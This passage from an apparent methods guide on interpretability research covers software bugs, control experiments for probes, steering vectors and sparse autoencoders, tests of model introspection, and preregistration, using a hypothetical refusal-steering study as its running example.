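The published percentiles imply a $\sigma_e$ of roughly 0.02. A score of 0.80 would become 0.799 for a neuron with a $\sigma_a$ of 0.5, but 0.67 for a neuron that barely varies, with a $\sigma_a$ of 0.03. For a strongly varying neuron, the errors should also have little effect on which 20 texts are chosen, because an error of 0.01 can only swap texts that were nearly tied.

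So the bug probably did little harm to explanations of neurons with strong, distinct activations. It could matter for neurons with weak activations, and for any analysis that counts a neuron as active above a low threshold, since an error of 0.17 is as large as GELU's entire negative range. The percentiles also describe GPT-2 small, while the main dataset covers GPT-2 XL, which has four times as many layers in which errors could build up. The notice gives no recomputed scores, so the effect on the published explanations can only be estimated.

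Most of the explanations had bigger problems, which a correct GELU would not have fixed. OpenAI reported at the outset that the vast majority scored poorly and that just over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the top 0.6% by GPT-4's own scoring and found a precision of 0.64, meaning that about a third of the activations these explanations predicted did not occur.

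A 32-bit comparison with the original GPT-2 would very likely have exposed the error. The median discrepancy was 0.009, which is 90 times the level that the TransformerLens guide treats as suspicious, although that level applies to logits and this discrepancy was in activations. In bf16, a discrepancy of this size would look like rounding error.

### Tokenisation, chat templates and stop tokens

A model's output depends on the tokens it receives, including padding and start-of-sequence tokens, and the defaults for these differ between models and libraries and change over time. The TransformerLens issue list on Ecosyste.ms includes a bug report about padding on a different side from Hugging Face, and a correction to the default start-of-sequence token for the Bloom models. In the forum thread *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions*, a user reports that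 the same left-padded text gave different outputs after a library upgrade.

Padding is filler that makes all prompts in a batch equally long. If the software pads on the right and the refusal group's script takes the activation at the last position in each row, it reads filler for every prompt except the longest. The probe may still do better than chance, since the activation at a filler token can contain information from the words before it.

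The chat template can change the behaviour under study. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) examines an error that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes in chat format but not in a simpler prompt format. If a paper names the model but not the template, readers can't tell which of these behaviours it explains.

Many projects generate replies with one program and measure activations with another. Zavattari and colleagues therefore required both programs to split the prompt into the same tokens, and a mismatch stopped the run. An external audit found that this check showed only that the two tokenisers agreed. It could not confirm that the replay matched what the model had received, because the harness had saved the text of each prompt but not the token numbers from the original run. The harness now saves both.

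Identical tokens can still produce different results. In another forum thread, *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment*, a user found that Hugging Face and vLLM, a program for fast text generation, gave different log-probabilities. The gap almost vanished in 32-bit precision.

In the OLMo-3 runs of the needless-questions study, the harness did not stop at the token that ends the model's turn. The answer then included the first word of the next turn, so "ACTION: d1" became "ACTION: d1user". The parser misread such replies, which made the unedited model look worse than it was and every edit compared with it look better.

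The refusal group could make the same mistake. Suppose the base model really fails on 40 of 100 requests and the fine-tuned model on 30. If a parsing bug adds 15 false failures to the base model's count alone, the apparent improvement grows from 10 requests to 25.

Zavattari and colleagues found the bug by comparing the unedited model's evaluation results with its behaviour when they first collected data. They disclose that the bug had favoured their method. On the repaired harness, OLMo-3 gave the opposite of the result they had predicted.

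After the repair, the unedited models' rates of needless questions were within 8 percentage points of the earlier rates in all 13 evaluations. Differences of about that size are expected from sampling, since comparing 300 old requests with 100 new ones at a rate near 88% gives chance differences of up to about 7 points. A bug that shifted the rate by 5 points could therefore go unnoticed. Rerunning the unedited model on the original prompts, without random sampling, would remove most of that noise, so the check could use a much tighter limit.

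### Which layer, which hook, and for how long

A hook is a function that runs when the program reaches a chosen part of the network and saves or changes the activation there. Researchers can easily hook the wrong layer because libraries number layers differently. Hugging Face's list of hidden states starts with the word vectors, so the output of block 16 is entry 17. Neighbouring layers usually hold similar vectors, so a probe trained one layer off will give similar accuracy.

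Comparing models at a single layer can mislead, even when the layer number is correct. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, used an asymmetry score to test whether adding harmful content to a request affects refusal more than removing it. At layer 16 the score was +0.82 for Llama-3.1-8B and −0.20 for OLMo-3-7B, which suggested that Llama's refusals are hard to reverse once harmful content triggers them. At layer 12 the scores were −0.28 and −0.54, and the gap between the models was 0.26 instead of 1.03.

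This is probably because Llama's answer is already determined by layer 16. Removing harmful content had a clear effect at layers 8, 12 and 14 but almost none at 16. The code worked correctly. The apparent difference between the models came from measuring one after its answer was determined and the other before or during that process. Testing several layers in each model, instead of a single layer chosen for both, would show this.

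How long an intervention stays active also affects the result. When a model writes a reply, the software processes the whole prompt once and then adds one token at a time, reusing the stored results from the prompt. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) replaced activations only while the model processed the prompt. If the replacement had continued after that, it would have copied the prompt's activations onto every generated token and disrupted the reply.

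*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests whether models can report on changes to their own activations, varies how long the hook stays active. The hook either remains active while the model answers a question about the change or is removed just before. Only an effect that persists after the hook is removed can have come from the earlier intervention alone. The refusal group likewise has to state whether it adds the steering vector at one token or at all of them, because the same $\alpha$ can have very different effects in the two cases.

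### Preprocessing and sparse autoencoders

Some libraries rewrite the weights before analysis. The rewriting leaves the model's predictions intact but changes its internal numbers. A common step is to fold a normalisation layer into the next weight matrix. If $\hat{x}$ is the normalised activation, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the layer's learned scale and shift, and the next matrix $W$ has bias $b$, then

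$$W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta) + b = (W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma))\,\hat{x} + (W\beta + b)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Both sides give the same output, but the matrix on the right is different, and so is the vector that enters it. A probe direction found at that point in one version may be wrong in the other.

TransformerLens applied this folding by default before version 3 and no longer does. It also used to subtract averages from certain weights, which changes the activations that pass between layers. A script ported to version 3 may therefore produce different activations, even with the same model and prompts. The right setting depends on the purpose. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends preprocessing for methods that trace logits back to individual components, and raw weights for matching Hugging Face's logits. Tuned Lens reads predictions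 from intermediate layers and applies the final normalisation itself, so its tutorial turns folding off.

The last of the three quiet bugs in the needless-questions study was of this type. The team used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) from Gemma Scope, a published collection for Google's Gemma models. Gemma Scope's developers had trained it on raw activations, but the harness supplied activations from a model with preprocessed weights. The SAE's sparsity looked healthy, but its reconstruction error of 8.65 was high enough that the team investigated, and they found the mismatch by reading the code.

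Correcting the mismatch reduced the error only to 8.58. The metric itself was unsuitable. A variance-normalised error typically has the form

$$E = \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $x_i$ is an activation, $\hat{x}_i$ is the SAE's reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. The study used pairs of nearly identical prompts, so the activations varied very little and the denominator was tiny. Suppose each activation has length 100, the SAE misses it by 18, and the activations lie about 6 from their average. The error is then $18^2/6^2 = 9$, even though the SAE is off by only 18% of the activation's length.

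Zavattari and colleagues switched to a relative error, which was 0.18, and recorded the change before running any later analysis. The change was reasonable, but relative error is a lenient test for their design. In the example above, an SAE that always returned the average activation would have a relative error of only 0.06, even though it erased every difference between the prompts. The paper gives no relative error for the mismatched version, so it is unclear whether the new metric would have revealed the original bug.

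A reconstruction score also depends on which tokens are measured. In a small test on five prompts, the same SAE had a variance-normalised error of 0.34 on ordinary words and 0.87 on the final formatting token, which is where the study intervened. A low average error over a whole text would hide the high error on that token.

Checking an SAE against its published score is still worthwhile, because the score comes from someone else's code. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) reports scores for 12 SAEs. The most useful score was GPT-2's prediction loss after the SAE's output replaced the real activations. For layer 7, this loss was 3.45, compared with about 3.3 for the unmodified model.

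A reader who tested layers 1 and 7 got a similar number of active features but a very different loss. The two researchers considered several possible causes: the position of the hook, padding, the dataset, and how each program handled one of the SAE's bias terms. The reader also suggested replacing the SAE's output with the true activations. This must return the original loss of 3.3, and any other value means the replacement code is faulty, regardless of the SAE's quality.

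### Scoring that overshoots

A test that sets only a minimum can pass a score that is too high to be correct. Reblitz-Richardson wanted to divide the refusal signal in OLMo-3 among the parts of the network that write it. The contributions should have added up to the whole signal, for a ratio of 1, but the ratio was 3.05. The automatic test accepted this because it required only a ratio of at least 0.90.

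OLMo-3 normalises the output of each attention or feed-forward block before adding it to the running total, and the calculation had skipped that step. For a block output $x$, the normalisation multiplies each entry by

$$g = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\mathrm{mean}(x^2)+\varepsilon}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying each part's contribution by the same $g$ brought the ratio to 0.9999. The omission had also distorted the division itself. The share credited to the feed-forward layers rose from 0.23 to 0.384 after the fix. Llama and Qwen models add the raw output, so the uncorrected calculation gives about 1 for them. The revised test accepts only ratios from 0.90 to 1.10.

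Bugs in the final scoring script often affect comparisons with small differences more than those with large ones. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas (2026) compared how well his own GPT-2-style models and OpenAI's followed instructions. ChatGPT found an error in the scoring code while reviewing a draft of his post. After the fix, OpenAI's models were still better, but the ranking of his own models had changed.

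### Turning the checks into conditions for running

A blocking check is an automatic test that, if it fails, stops a run from producing data. The same test in a separate notebook is easy to skip, particularly when the results look right. The checks below cover the faults described in this section that an automatic test can catch.

| Check | Condition for passing | Faults it can catch |
|---|---|---|
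| Different prompts, same final token | Activations differ at the final token | Broken attention, empty weights |
| Port against reference, 32-bit, no preprocessing | Largest logit difference below 0.0001 | Wrong activation function, position encoding or scaling |
| Generating and measuring programs | Identical token numbers | Template, start token, truncation |
| Unedited model on its earlier prompts, no sampling | At least 99% of scored answers agree | Stop tokens, parser, changed settings |
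| True activations in place of the SAE's output | Original loss returns | Faulty replacement code |
| SAE on its developer's data | Loss within 0.05 of the published value | Wrong layer, preprocessing or bias convention |
| Sum of attributed contributions | Between 0.90 and 1.10 of the total | Skipped normalisation, missing parts |

The limits for logits and attribution come from the TransformerLens guide and Reblitz-Richardson. The 99% figure comes from the rule that the consistency-training study used for merges. The SAE limit of 0.05 is a judgement, which a group can improve by measuring how much the loss varies between batches. A model too large to run in 32-bit precision may need the bf16 limit of 0.01, but a fault like the GELU one could then go undetected.

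If the measuring library simply wraps the Hugging Face code, its logits will almost always match Hugging Face's, even if both are wrong. The model developer's own code or a published benchmark score is then a more informative reference.

Blocking checks can miss faults that their designers did not anticipate. *Human Interventions as Labels* states in its introduction that such checks caught all five bugs, but its appendix describes three that were found in other ways. The test that caught the broken port became blocking only afterwards, an audit comparison exposed the missed stop token, and the team found the SAE mismatch by reading code. These cases are a good argument for turning each new bug into a permanent test, as the team did for all three, and for having someone read the code.

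### Settings a paper must report

Most of these faults are invisible to a reader who doesn't know the settings. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* shows how little space a useful record takes. One appendix gives the framework, the number format, the exact modules with hooks, the shape of the saved activations, the decoding method, the length limit, and the steps at which the hook changes anything. For a study like the refusal group's, the record should contain:

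- The versions of the model code, the tokeniser and the interpretability library, together with the number format and the attention implementation.
- One complete prompt as the model received it, with its token numbers, the system prompt, the template and the padding side.
- The decoding method, the length limit, the stop tokens and any repetition penalty.
- The exact module and token position of each hook, whether layer numbering starts at the word vectors, and the other layers that the group tried.
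- The steering strength $\alpha$, the length of the vector compared with a typical activation, and the tokens at which the hook was active.
- Every preprocessing step applied to the weights.
- The SAE's release name, the formula for its reconstruction error, and the error on the study's own prompts at the tokens it analyses.
- The scoring script, and the number of replies that it could not parse for each model.
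- The measured value for each blocking check, since "passed" could mean a logit difference of 0.00002 or 0.009, depending on the limit.

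## Choosing controls that can expose a false finding

The refusal group's finding can still be false even if its software passes every check described so far. Something other than a refusal direction may explain why the probe sorts 95% of unseen requests correctly and why the steering vector raises the refusal rate.

A control tests a rival explanation for a result. Researchers remove what they think produced the result, keep everything else the same, and measure again. If the result remains, their explanation is wrong. Each control tests a different rival explanation, so researchers have to choose controls that fit their claim, ideally before they see the data.

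| Control | Rival explanation | Result that would sink the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Train the probe on shuffled labels | The probe fits noise in a small dataset | Shuffled probes often score as well as the real one |
| Classify from the text alone | The wording gives the answer away | A classifier that sees only the words matches the probe |
| Steer along random directions of equal norm | Any push of that size changes refusals | Random directions change the refusal rate as much |
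| Repeat the analysis on randomly initialised weights | The data or the architecture creates the pattern without any learning | The random model scores as well as the trained one |
| Ask an unrelated question under the same steering | Steering shifts every answer the same way | The unrelated answer shifts as much |
| Plant a known effect | The method is too blunt to find anything | The method misses the planted effect, so a null result can't count as an absence |

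### Controls for probes and steering vectors

A probe trained on a small dataset can beat chance by luck, and it is easy to underestimate by how much. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* trained probes to tell runs with altered activations from unaltered ones and tested them on 48 held-out examples. It then shuffled the labels and retrained each probe 200 times. The shuffled probes averaged about 50%, but roughly one in twenty reached 62.5%, so a score of 62% on a test set of this size would be weak evidence of a real effect. The real probes scored 95.8% on one model and 75.0% on another. No shuffled probe matched them, which puts the chance of getting such scores by luck below 0.005.

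The study's automatic check failed anyway because it compared the largest shuffled margin with a fixed limit. The largest of 200 draws usually exceeds the largest of 5, so running more shuffles made the check harder to pass. The paper reports the failure and explains that the real score should be compared with the spread of the shuffled scores.

A probe that beats shuffled labels has found a real pattern, but the pattern may be in the input words. Ji-An and colleagues showed a model sentences with labels computed from its own hidden states, then had it label new sentences. They took success as a sign of introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined the experiment by training simple probes on the word vectors alone, before any layer had processed them. These probes matched or beat the model.

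They also shuffled the labels before training the probe that defined the hidden-state direction. The resulting direction still existed inside the model, but it no longer tracked what the sentences meant. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the most common label. The model had very likely been labelling the sentences by their content, which any outside reader could do. If a word-only classifier also reaches 95% on the refusal group's requests, the group needs new requests in which harmful and harmless versions share most of their words.

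Steering needs a different control, because adding any large vector disturbs a model, and a disturbed model may refuse more often. Researchers usually check for this with random vectors of the same norm. That test is weaker than it seems, because a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any particular direction the model uses, so it usually disturbs the output less than a meaningful vector of the same norm.

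*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* tries to adjust the strength of random vectors until they shift the model's next-token probabilities as much as the real intervention does. This worked for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with divergences of 0.231 and 0.234. For Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the random vector overshot, with a divergence of 0.080 against 0.057 for the real intervention. The other six models had only a weaker control that matched random vectors by norm.

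### When steering makes a small model say yes

In the best-known test of model introspection, researchers inject a steering vector for a concept such as "bread" and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. A "yes" could be a report about the model's internal state, or the injection could make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question.

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how far an injection moved the model towards "yes":

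$$\Delta = \big[\text{logit(Yes)} - \text{logit(No)}\big]_{\text{injected}} - \big[\text{logit(Yes)} - \text{logit(No)}\big]_{\text{baseline}}$$

They computed $\Delta$ for the introspection question, then repeated the same injections with factual questions whose answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. If the model detects the injection, $\Delta$ should be large for the introspection question and close to zero for the factual ones.

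Across 40 settings (eight layers and five strengths), the introspection and factual shifts were almost equal, with a correlation of 0.999. The mean difference was −0.006 logits, which changes the odds of "yes" by less than 1%, and the spread was 0.033. The claim is refuted by the near-equality of the shifts, not by the correlation alone. If the introspection shift had always been twice the factual one, the correlation would also have been close to 1, but there would have been a real difference to explain.

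The paper's appendix gives the same correlation and the same −0.006 as the main text, but for a different sweep, with 12 settings and a question about whether 1 + 1 = 3. It treats −0.006 as the shift on the control question alone and concludes that the model shows "genuine sensitivity" to the injection. Two different sweeps are very unlikely to agree to the third decimal place, so at least one of the descriptions is probably wrong. The main text is more believable because it plots the individual points. A forum post, *Introspection or entropy?*, also found that injection raises the "yes" logit in open models on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" Still, anyone relying on the exact figures should rerun the code first.

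If the main text is right, a "yes" from Llama-3.1-8B is no evidence that it detected the injection. Information about the injection can still reach the model's answer, but only in some settings. Hahami and colleagues also injected a vector into one of several numbered sentences and asked which one, a question that a general push towards "yes" can't help answer. At the best layer and strength, the 8B model picked the right sentence about 88% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Averaged over all layers and strengths in a ten-sentence version, it was right only 16.8% of the time, against 10% for guessing. The 1B model was at or below chance.

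### Does detection survive in larger models?

The original experiment, in Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), used much larger models. Lindsey injected the same concept vectors into Claude Opus 4.1 while it answered unrelated yes-or-no questions, and found no increase in "yes" answers.

Counting answers is a weaker test than comparing logits, because an easy factual question can hide a bias that changes the answer to the introspection question. For example, an injection might add 2 to the "yes" logit on every question. If the model starts with a 0.01% probability of saying the Earth is flat, the injection raises it to about 0.07%, and "yes" will still almost never appear. If the model starts with a 20% probability of reporting an injected thought, the same injection raises it to 65%.

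The results in *Latent Introspection* (2026) show why the choice of controls matters. Injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with an obvious answer, but by up to 25.8 points on questions the model often gets wrong. The largest shift on an introspection question was 39.1 points, but in several conditions the shift was larger on the questions the model often gets wrong than on the introspection questions. Gaussian noise of the same norm had almost no effect. *Latent Introspection* concedes that these controls can't establish introspection.

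Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran the most demanding set of unrelated questions on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Without an injection, neither model claimed to detect one, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. With injections of 821 concepts, Qwen's detection rate ranged from 3.6% to 53.9% depending on the layer, counting only coherent answers. Zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%, so the lowest detection rates are weak evidence of detection, but the highest are far above that rate.

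Answers to plain factual questions showed little general bias towards "yes". Lederman and Mahowald also measured logits on these questions and found that injection moved them towards "no". On the introspection question, injection moved the middle layers strongly towards "yes", even in trials where the model's final answer was "no". A uniform push towards "yes" can't explain both shifts, which answers the worry about counting.

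Control questions that resembled the introspection prompt were harder to pass. At many layers, the models were as likely to report an injection into *another* model as into themselves. At one of its better settings, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The rate for the real question was higher than either. However, Lederman and Mahowald had chosen these layers and strengths because the rate for "another model" was low there, and this selection makes the gap look larger. Testing new concepts at only the chosen settings would show how much of the gap is real.

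In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single "yes" direction inside the model explained detection. If it did, a vector and its exact opposite could not both trigger detection. For 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma3-27B detects fairly often, they steered the model along the difference between the two concepts, then in reverse. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs. One direction still matters a lot, because replacing only the part of the vectors along it cut detection from 66.1% to 39.0%.

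They also tested Gemma before its post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It claimed to detect an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and about 40% of trials with one. A paper that reported only the trials with an injection could have presented the 40% as a detection rate.

So a general yes-bias probably explains the small-model result, but not everything in the larger models. It is still unclear what the larger models detect. Singh and colleagues added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt, without editing its activations. Four open models often labelled these trials as injections, even when told to distinguish prompting from injection, so their "yes" may mean only that something is unusual. Lederman and Mahowald's results fit this reading, since 74.8% of the wrong concepts that Qwen named were "apple", regardless of which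 concept had been injected.

### Interpretable features from a random transformer

Repeating an analysis on a model with random weights tests whether a pattern comes from what the trained model has learned. The best-known use of this control on SAEs is *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025). The paper first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the newer title presents the result as a failure of the metrics.

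The team trained SAEs on open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with several random versions. For some versions, they replaced the trained weights with random ones of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the word vectors. Another version was the model before its first training step. The team also ran the trained model on noise instead of word vectors, where no feature should have a consistent meaning.

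They scored 100 features from each SAE automatically. As in OpenAI's study of GPT-2 neurons, a language model described each feature from texts that activated it. The language model then read new texts with certain words marked and used the description to judge whether the marked words activated the feature. The score was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct example ranks above an incorrect one, so 0.5 means guessing. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise version scored close to 0.5. For the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

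Other interpretability researchers replied that the scoring method accounts for part of this. A feature that responds to a single word, such as "span", is trivial to describe and predict, and SAEs on random models find many such features. Information about individual words is enough to score well, as it was for the probes on randomised copies of BERT.

Data from Heap and colleagues support the reply. They measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different words. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random models. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. Spread alone doesn't measure abstraction, since the noise version had the highest spread of all. A feature suggests a learned concept only if it both scores well and responds to many different words.

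The random-weights control is still useful against the common claim that a high average score shows an SAE has found what a model learned. A model with random weights has learned nothing, yet an SAE trained on it can also get a high average score. If the refusal group finds a feature described as "requests for dangerous information", it should check whether the feature responds to anything besides the word "bomb", and whether an SAE trained on a random-weights model finds a similar one.

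Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised the SAE by holding some of its parts at or near their random starting values and training the rest. These SAEs scored close to ordinary ones on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing with single features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

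The best of the random controls was not fully random. Each feature's direction could move until its cosine similarity with its starting value fell to 0.8, which leaves room for a learned component 0.6 times as long as the whole vector. Freezing the directions completely gives a cleaner control. Ordinary SAEs clearly beat that control at editing, scoring 0.72–0.74 against 0.57–0.62, but barely beat it at probing.

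### Why a null result needs a positive control

A study may find no effect because its method could not have detected one. Only a positive control, which tests the method on a case with a known effect, can rule this out.

Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, as in real text. All four explained about 71% of the variance, which looks good, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, almost always the most frequent ones. If the refusal group trained an SAE on general web text and found no refusal feature, this would be very weak evidence that the model lacks one, because refusals are rare in such text.

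*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* handles its null result much more carefully. It altered the activations of eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. The main comparison used 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs on two of the models, and the AUROC of the answers was 0.5007.

That number could mean that the models can't report the change, that the change left no trace to report, or that the scoring pipeline was broken. The earlier probes distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones, so the change did leave a trace. To test the pipeline, the study fine-tuned one of the models to report such changes, then tested it on 100 directions that were not in its training data. The fine-tuned model was right on all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones.

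The study also states how large an effect it can exclude. A difference that isn't statistically significant may only reflect too little data, so the paper uses an equivalence test. For an estimate $\hat\theta$ with standard error $\mathrm{SE}$, the smallest advantage over guessing that the data exclude at significance level $\alpha$ is

$$\delta = (\hat\theta - 0.5) + z_{1-\alpha}\,\mathrm{SE}$$

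where $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the usual normal cut-off, 1.64 for $\alpha = 0.05$. This put the models' advantage below 0.11 percentage points of AUROC.

This tight bound covers only sampling error. The main analysis dropped pairs with answers that could not be parsed. Counting those answers as "no change" moved the study's other measure of discrimination, $d'$ (zero for guessing), from +0.004 to −0.122, a far larger shift than the statistical uncertainty. The null also applies only to the models' yes-or-no answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct always gave the same answer, but its confidence in that answer separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

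The positive control, a model that scores 200 out of 200, gives a very strong signal, and a pipeline that detects it might still miss a weak one. A planted effect should be about as small as the one to be ruled out.

LoRA adapters make it easy to build a positive control for a null result. Suppose the refusal group finds that medical fine-tuning left the refusal direction unchanged. It can train a second adapter to weaken refusals and confirm that the same analysis detects a change. It can then apply that adapter, unmerged, at a half, a quarter and an eighth of its scale. If the analysis detects the version that lowers the refusal rate by 5 percentage points but misses the one that lowers it by 2, the paper can rule out a disturbance of the larger size but not the smaller.

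## Preregistering an interpretability experiment

Suppose the refusal group's steering vector has no real effect on the medical model. The group tries 5 steering strengths at each of the model's 32 layers, which makes 160 settings. It treats a change in the refusal rate as real if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. On average, 160 × 0.05 = 8 settings will pass this test by chance. The group could then write up the best of them and report every number accurately, even though the effect isn't real.

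If the 160 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false pass would be

$$1 - 0.95^{160} \approx 0.9997$$

The 160 settings aren't independent, because neighbouring layers hold similar vectors and every setting uses the same requests. Correlation leaves the average number of false passes at 8 but makes them cluster. If the settings behaved like 20 independent groups of 8, the chance of at least one false pass would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If all 160 moved together, the chance would be only 5%, but every setting would pass in those studies. A run of ten neighbouring layers that all pass is therefore weaker evidence than ten independent passes would be.

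The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each setting would need a p-value below about 0.03%. The correction works however correlated the tests are, although it is too strict when the settings nearly duplicate one another. It also requires counting every test that was run, which few people do. If the group also tried each setting at three token positions and with two scripts for counting refusals, it ran 960 tests.

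### Choosing on one split and testing on another

A simpler fix is to divide the requests into a discovery set and a held-out set. The group tries all 160 settings on the discovery set, picks the best one, and tests only that setting on the held-out set.

Suppose the model refuses 50% of the requests at every setting, and each split has 100 requests. By chance alone, the measured refusal rate has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The highest of 160 independent results will typically be about 2.7 standard deviations above the average, so the best setting on the discovery split will have a refusal rate of about 63%. On the held-out split, that setting's expected rate is still 50%, and its chance of a false pass is the usual 5%.

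Holding out requests works only if the group tests on them once. If the chosen setting fails and the group tries the runner-up on the same held-out requests, the chance of a false pass rises to nearly 10%. The splits also must not overlap in content. Zavattari and colleagues, who studied agents that ask needless questions, wrote their requests in pairs with identical wording and kept each pair within one split.

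Their study also measures how much the choice of split matters, which is rarely done. They first searched for the best layer using the test episodes. An AI reviewer they had told to refute their claims objected, so they chose the layer and steering strength again using only training episodes. The chosen layer stayed the same for four of the five model families. For OLMo-3-7B, the new choice turned 72% of needless questions into direct actions, compared with 80% for the layer that did best on the test episodes.

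An inflation of 8 points hardly matters for an effect of 72%, especially since random directions at the chosen layers changed nothing, but it would matter a great deal for an effect of 10%. The team had also already run its search on the test episodes. Choosing the layer by a mechanical rule left little room for the earlier results to influence the choice, but new episodes would have been a cleaner test.

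### From booked predictions to a frozen plan

Splitting the data fixes the choice of layer and strength but leaves other choices open, such as which replies to exclude, which metric to use, and how large an effect counts as success. Preregistration fixes those too, through a dated record of the hypotheses, analysis and pass criteria made before anyone sees the relevant data. Analyses in the record are confirmatory, while any that researchers choose after seeing data are exploratory, which is acceptable if the paper says so.

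Interpretability researchers used looser forms of preregistration before they adopted the term. While studying a network trained to find cheese in mazes, Alex Turner and colleagues wrote down individual predictions about their experiments to guard against hindsight. In March 2023, before releasing the results, they invited readers to record predictions too. In May 2024, Stephen Casper published ten predictions, each with a probability, about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would accomplish. By his count, the paper accomplished three of the ten, which were the three he had thought more likely than not.

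Predictions like these show whether a result surprised anyone, but researchers can still adjust the analysis until it gives the expected answer, because the predictions don't specify the method of analysis.

### The procedure

1. Explore on the discovery split. Nothing is off limits here, including trying all 160 settings.

2. Freeze the plan. It should be specific enough that a stranger could run the test and reach the same verdict. For the refusal group it might look like this:

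| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Adding the refusal direction makes the medical model refuse harmless requests more often |
| Model | Base model and adapter, identified by hash; adapter unmerged; bf16 |
| Held-out data | 200 harmless requests in a hashed file, none a paraphrase of a discovery request |
| Setting | Output of layer 14, $\alpha = 6$, at every generated token |
| Direction | Mean activation on 150 harmful discovery requests minus the mean on 150 harmless ones |
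| Control | 19 random directions of the same norm |
| Pass | Refusals rise by at least 15 percentage points, and by more than under any random direction |
| Fail | Refusals rise by less than 5 points, or by no more than under the best random direction |
| Anything else | Inconclusive |
| Unreadable replies | Count as non-refusals |
| Stopping rule | One run on all 200 requests; no requests added afterwards |
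| Faults | If a blocking check fails, fix the code, rerun everything and log it |

The number of random directions sets the false positive rate. If the refusal direction were no better than a random one, it would still have a 1 in 20 chance of beating all 19. A real plan would add other controls, because random directions alone are a weak control, as the previous section explains.

The 15-point threshold should be well below the effect the group saw while exploring. If the true effect were exactly 15 points, about half of properly conducted runs would fall short of it. With 200 requests, a rise from 10% to 25% has an uncertainty of roughly 4 points, so a true effect of 25 points would pass comfortably.

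3. Give the plan a date that other people can check, for example by depositing it with a public registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF). A registry can usually keep a plan private until the paper appears.

4. Run the blocking checks, then run the held-out test once. Report the measured value for every criterion, including the failed ones.

5. Log each later change to the plan, with its date, its reason and what the group knew when it made the change.

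### A worked example with six predictions per model

Language models doing long calculations sometimes write one wrong plus or minus sign and then carry out every later step correctly. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) asked which layers write that sign and whether intervening there could change it. They studied five open models on two tasks, determinants of 4×4 matrices and integration by parts.

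The researchers replayed each model's own solution up to the disputed sign and measured the sign lead, which is the logit of the sign the model wrote minus the logit of the other sign. The written sign flips if the lead drops below zero. To steer the model, they subtracted a "sign direction" from the activations.

The team used 1,000 discovery cases to choose the layers, the direction and the pass thresholds, and reserved 2,253 new cases for the test. Between 31 August and 15 September 2026, they then took one model at a time and committed its plan to git, together with the held-out data files and the list of target layers.

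Every plan makes the same six predictions, with pass bars that differ from model to model. One example of each shows how they worked:

| Prediction | Example of a frozen bar | Held-out result |
|---|---|---|
| The network decides the sign late | Qwen: lead peaks at layer 60 or later in at least 60% of cases | 61.2%, confirmed |
| The chosen layers push towards the written sign | Gemma: mean push above zero at layers 55 and 58 | +0.913 and −0.353, near-miss |
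| One direction separates minus from plus | Qwen: minus cases score lower than plus cases at layers 75 and 78 | Order reversed, miss |
| Removing the sign signal changes the lead | Phi: removal does almost nothing, mean shift no lower than −1.0 | −0.192, confirmed |
| The signal also affects correct answers | Mistral: steering breaks at least 40% of them | 73.8%, confirmed |
| Steering flips errors and a random direction doesn't | Phi: steering flips at most 10% | 4.1%, confirmed |

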